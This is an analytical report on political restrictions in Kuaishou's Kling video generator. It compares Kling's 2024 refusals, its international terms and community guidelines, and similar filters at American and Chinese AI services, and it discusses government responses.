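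The volunteers judged that 67.2% of Gen-2's clips for politically sensitive prompts contained such content, compared with 14.3% for the American service Pika. Miao and colleagues attribute Pika's low score to a text filter that recognised political keywords. The category combines insulting depictions of politicians, sensitive historical events and hate symbols, so the score does not show which of these the filter caught. A weak generator can also score low. Open-Sora had no filter but scored only 24.5%, partly because it could not depict the scenes well.

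| System | Political limit | Stated reason | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling, 2024 | Xi, the 1989 protests, democracy in China | None | Interim Measures in mainland China; doubtful for users abroad |
| ERNIE-ViLG, 2022 | Political names, places and phrases, some of them foreign | Unspecified "relevant rules" | Probably older Chinese censorship rules |
| Midjourney, from 2022 | Xi | Avoiding "drama" and protecting access in China | None cited |
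| Midjourney, 2024 | Biden and Trump | The coming presidential election | None cited |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Faces of public figures | Published moderation policy | None cited |

Kling's refusals differ from the American examples most clearly in scope. Midjourney and OpenAI restricted pictures of particular people, or of public figures in general. Kling also refused prompts about a historical event and a political idea, neither of which risks faking a real person's actions. Pika's keyword filter may have been closer to Kling's in scope, but the benchmark does not list the words it blocked.

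Midjourney also had more freedom than Kuaishou to change its rules. It could have lifted its ban on Xi whenever Holz changed his mind, and people who disliked the ban could use a competitor with other rules. Kuaishou can't lift a similar ban for users in mainland China without risking the suspension of its service, and its domestic competitors answer to the same regulator.

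## Kling's rules for users outside China

Kuaishou can relax Kling's restrictions more freely outside China than inside it. The Interim Measures cover services to the mainland public, and Kling's international users now have a contract with a Singapore company. That company's written rules do not mention Xi Jinping, the 1989 protests or democracy in China, but they give it enough discretion to refuse prompts about all three.

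### The service in late 2026

Kuaishou released the full version of Kling 4.0 on 15 October 2026. According to 东方财富网's *AI影视火爆 可灵Kling 4.0重磅发布* (2026), it generates clips of up to 30 seconds, compared with five in July 2024, and accepts prompts of up to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It also adds further scene directions to the user's prompt, so the service can change a political subject without refusing the prompt. Kuaishou released an image generator on 17 November, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026).

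Kling now operates separately from Kuaishou, with its own offices and staff, but Kuaishou still holds a majority stake. The journalist 杨 reports in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* that Kling raised $2.8 billion in July 2026 from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The deal valued Kling at about $18 billion, slightly more than Kuaishou's market value. By March, Kling's annualized revenue had passed $500 million.

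Kuaishou does not appear to publish how much of that revenue comes from abroad. 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) covers the company's third-quarter results in detail, including overseas e-commerce, but has no overseas figure for Kling. 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) divides Kling's revenue only between businesses that use the API and professional creators who subscribe. China Daily's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025) gives an older figure of 200 million videos for users worldwide, which presumably includes China.

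People can also use Kling through other companies' products. Adobe offers two previous-generation models, Kling 3.0 and 3.0 Omni, in Firefly, its service for generating images and video. Adobe tells users to judge whether content from partner models suits their project, and its description of the integration doesn't mention political filters. If Firefly sends requests to Kling's servers, a prompt may pass through both companies' filters, and a user who got an unexplained error could not tell which company had refused it.

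### The terms of service

Kling AI (2026) last updated its international terms of service on 21 April. The contract is with "Kling AI Pte. Ltd. and its affiliates", which presumably include Kuaishou. Singapore law governs the contract, and users must take disputes to individual arbitration there. The company limits its liability to what the user paid in the previous six months, so someone on a free account would have little to gain by contesting a refusal.

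Users may not use Kling for "any political, commercial or unauthorized purpose" without written consent. Examples include political campaigning, advocacy and lobbying. The clause applies to the reason for making a clip, regardless of what it shows, so a campaign advertisement about road repairs would break it but a historian's reconstruction of the 1989 protests might not. A prompt filter checks only the wording of a request, so it is poorly suited to enforcing a rule about purpose.

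Paying members have more freedom to use their clips commercially. The separate paid-service terms (Kling AI, 2026), which prevail if the two documents conflict, allow any commercial use except developing or offering competing products. The list of membership benefits includes no similar permission for political use.

Other clauses in the main terms are much broader. They prohibit material that is offensive, inflammatory or intended to embarrass people, which would cover a good deal of political satire. They also prohibit anything objectionable in the company's "sole judgment". The company may close an account at any time, "for any reason or no reason". Online services commonly reserve such powers, so these clauses are not evidence of Chinese censorship, but they do allow Kling to refuse a political prompt without citing a more specific rule.

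Kling's terms add political restrictions for only one country, India. Users there may not share content that endangers India's unity or sovereignty, disrupts friendly foreign relations, threatens public order or insults another nation. The ban on insulting another nation could cover an Indian user's clip mocking China. The terms have no equivalent clause about China's unity or sovereignty.

### The political section of the guidelines

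The community guidelines, which are part of the contract, contain more specific rules. Kling AI (2026) released the current version on 8 September, and it took effect the same day. The first of its eight groups of prohibitions, "Political Security and Social Order", contains four rules. They apply to creating content as well as publishing it, so a clip that a user keeps private can still break them.

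The first rule prohibits incitement to bring down a lawful government or upset the constitutional order, but only by violent or otherwise illegal means. Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans inciting subversion without that limit. Read literally, the Kling rule would allow a clip that calls for peaceful and lawful political change.

The second rule prohibits false information meant to interfere with elections or referendums, such as made-up claims about voting rules, candidate eligibility or results. The third prohibits impersonating government agencies, official media or public health authorities to publish misleading information that may cause panic or disrupt social order. A company in a democracy could easily adopt both rules, since neither depends on Chinese political doctrine.

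The fourth rule is a catch-all. It prohibits any other content that breaks the law in the user's country or region, as well as content that "endangers national security or social stability", without specifying whose. A user in France would naturally read this as French security and stability, but Kling could apply the phrase to China, and both ideas also appear in Article 4.

Unlike Article 4, the guidelines also do not require users to uphold core socialist values, and they do not prohibit separatism or harm to the nation's image. Under the written rules, a user abroad has considerably more freedom than a user in mainland China.

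Some rules outside the political section could affect political clips. The guidelines prohibit insulting or defaming people, insulting the dead, and turning victims of real disasters into parody or entertainment. They also prohibit false information that is fabricated, taken out of context or deliberately exaggerated. Applied strictly, this last rule could cover an invented scene with a real politician, even if the scene is plainly a joke.

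Kling AI enforces the guidelines with software, human reviewers and user reports. Its possible responses range from blocking generation to closing an account. Users can appeal, but an appeal is hard to write if they received only an error that gave no reason.

### How the rules fit the refused prompts

None of the specific rules clearly covers the prompts that Kling refused in 2024.

| Prompt | Closest rules in 2026 | Difficulty |
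|---|---|---|
| Xi walking down a street | Insults and misuse of a person's likeness | The scene is harmless and insults nobody |
| The Tiananmen Square protests | Social stability; violent content | The first fits only if it means stability in China, and a clip of the protests need not show violence |
| Democracy in China | Political purposes; unlawful overthrow | The phrase reveals no purpose and calls for no action |

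The clause on objectionable material could cover all three, but it is broad enough to cover almost anything. A user who read every rule still could not predict these refusals. The documents also date from 2026, so they do not show which rules applied in July 2024.

Kling has separate contracts for Chinese customers. 可灵 AI's agreement for paid API access, which appears on Amazon's cloud marketplace in China, incorporates a Chinese user agreement and privacy policy. The separate contracts do not establish that these customers' prompts go through different filters. Article 4 applies to the mainland service regardless of the contract's terms.

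It is unclear whether Kling still refuses the three prompts. No independent test is known to have repeated them on a later version, either on Kling's own site or through a partner such as Adobe. The terms prohibit automated scripts, which would hinder a large audit through the website, but they would not stop someone from entering three prompts by hand. A lack of interest therefore probably explains the absence of a published repeat better than the terms do.

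### Why Chinese limits might apply abroad

Kuaishou may have used one filter for everyone because that was easiest. It released Kling worldwide seven weeks after unveiling it in China, which left little time to design a second set of political restrictions. The Chinese and international sites probably shared a base model. Convenience is the best-supported explanation for the 2024 refusals, although the evidence is circumstantial.

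The current guidelines also show signs of a shared origin. They cover Kling's "mini programs", small apps that run inside a larger one and are most common in China. One group of rules is headed "Violations of Public Order and Good Morals", a standard expression in Chinese civil law. The company probably adapted the guidelines from a Chinese text, but it could still have run separate filters.

Alibaba Cloud sells access to Kling through a service in its Beijing region, and calls fail unless the model, address and access key all belong to the same region. A provider that can separate customers this way is also technically able to give them different filters. By 2026 Kling had an international contract and its own guidelines for users abroad, so lack of time is a much weaker explanation for any remaining refusals.

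Chinese chatbots offer a partial comparison with Kling. For its report *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen from accounts set to New York. RSF concluded that censorship and state propaganda were built into the chatbots. But it set the language to simplified Chinese, so the services might have treated the tester as a mainland user despite the location.

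Pressure on Kling's parent company, Kuaishou, is also a plausible explanation. Kuaishou's main business is in China, where regulators can punish it, and three of Kling's large investors answer to the same authorities. Clips made abroad can also easily reach viewers in China. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* reports that videos made with Sora and Google's Veo are popular on Chinese social media. It also reports that the CAC had removed more than 540,000 pieces of AI content and acted against more than 13,000 accounts before the Lunar New Year.

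A Kling video mocking Xi would be especially awkward for Kuaishou because it might carry the product's name. The terms require users to label clips as Kling's work unless they have written permission not to, and the guidelines prohibit removing AI labels without authorisation. Paying members can have the watermark removed, but the clip might still be traceable. Kuaishou therefore has good reason to worry about foreign users' clips, but there is no public evidence that the CAC or any other authority told it to restrict them.

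Ordinary caution may have contributed as well. American companies also refuse political images, as with Midjourney's ban on Xi and the political keyword filter that Miao and colleagues found in Pika. More recently, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten leading AI models, including some from outside China. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive countries.

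The Oversight Board's result makes it harder to blame Chinese law for every refusal that protects an authoritarian government. But the Board's prompts asked for criticism, and none of the three prompts Kling refused did. Caution about defamation or deepfakes also does little to explain why Kling refused "democracy in China".

### The dispute over Chinese models abroad

Critics of Chinese models worry that foreign users will import China's political restrictions along with the technology. Global Voices quotes Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, warning that adopting DeepSeek's model overseas could spread China's "domestic social governance system".

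*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested language models from ten companies, including products that other developers had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of what the report calls information guidance, which includes promoting the official view as well as withholding facts. Developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it. The report also cites local versions in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censored human rights content or promoted restricted definitions of rights.

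The official Chinese account could reach many people through Chinese language models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the starting point for 39% of the adapted models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. In a survey of 292 European AI users, 87% were willing to use Chinese language models. Colville and colleagues add that the licences often let developers hide which model they started with, so people may encounter the official account without knowing its source.

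This argument applies only partly to Kling. A chatbot can give a slanted answer to someone who does not know the facts, but a user who asks for a particular scene can usually see whether the video shows it, and an error is even easier to notice. Firefly also shows Kling's name, and Adobe attaches Content Credentials, which record how the clip was made and with which model. The concern is stronger for products that use Kling's API without naming it, because their customers could run into its political restrictions and blame the product's developer.

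HRIC fears that political censorship will come to count as a normal part of AI safety. It notes that China launched WAICO, a 29-country organisation for cooperation on AI, in July 2026, the same month as Moonshot's Kimi K3. In HRIC's own test, Kimi K3 would not evaluate Xi or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, but it evaluated Donald Trump in detail. Such a change is possible, but HRIC's examples concern a Chinese model's behaviour and do not show that another WAICO member has adopted Chinese content rules.

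Chinese origin alone also explains less than some of these warnings imply. *InfoOps Bench* tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 points lower than on other political prompts. The benchmark partly attributes two Chinese laboratories' low scores to political censorship.

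American models can absorb Chinese propaganda without a Chinese company being involved. Osmonbekov (2026) reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in Nature found that Chinese state-controlled media enters AI training data and can influence answers about China. Avoiding Chinese products would therefore not remove every official Chinese narrative, but it would avoid a filter like the one Kling appeared to use in 2024, when politically sensitive prompts returned an error message.

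ChinaTalk reports that a large share of the users of Chinese AI video tools are in developing countries. It argues that heavy restrictions would make it hard to attract people abroad who expect the creative freedom that international competitors offer. If so, Chinese companies would have to relax their filters or lose customers.

Kling's business gives little support to that prediction so far. Its customers make advertisements, short dramas, games and films, and most of them probably never need a clip of Xi. 杨 reports that revenue growth slowed from 300% to 200% in the most recent quarter, but attributes the competitive pressure to the quality of ByteDance's Seedance and the prices of Alibaba's and MiniMax's tools, and all three companies are Chinese. Some international demand also moved to Chinese platforms after OpenAI closed Sora, which weakened the competition that was expected to hurt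 companies that filter heavily.

The commercial argument is stronger against broad filters than narrow ones. If Kling blocked every crowd, flag or government building, film studios would notice quickly. Blocking a few Chinese subjects costs the company little, though it matters a great deal to a journalist, teacher or exile who wants to depict them.

### Government responses

Governments have paid more attention to political content in Chinese chatbots than in video generators. In April 2025 Taiwan's foreign ministry publicised a report by the US House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the ministry's post, which Global Voices reproduces, DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on sensitive subjects such as Taiwan in 85% of cases. Because that figure includes altered answers and depends on which questions the testers chose, it is not comparable with the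 much lower rate that Pan and Xu measured for DeepSeek, which counted only refusals.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the research by Colville and colleagues, who alone are responsible for its conclusions. They identify a gap in the EU's AI Act that could let Europeans receive Chinese government narratives from a chatbot without learning that it runs on a Chinese model. More disclosure would help with this, but it would not make a hosted service such as Kling explain its refusals. No government is known to have taken action in 2025 or 2026 over political refusals by Kling or another Chinese video generator.
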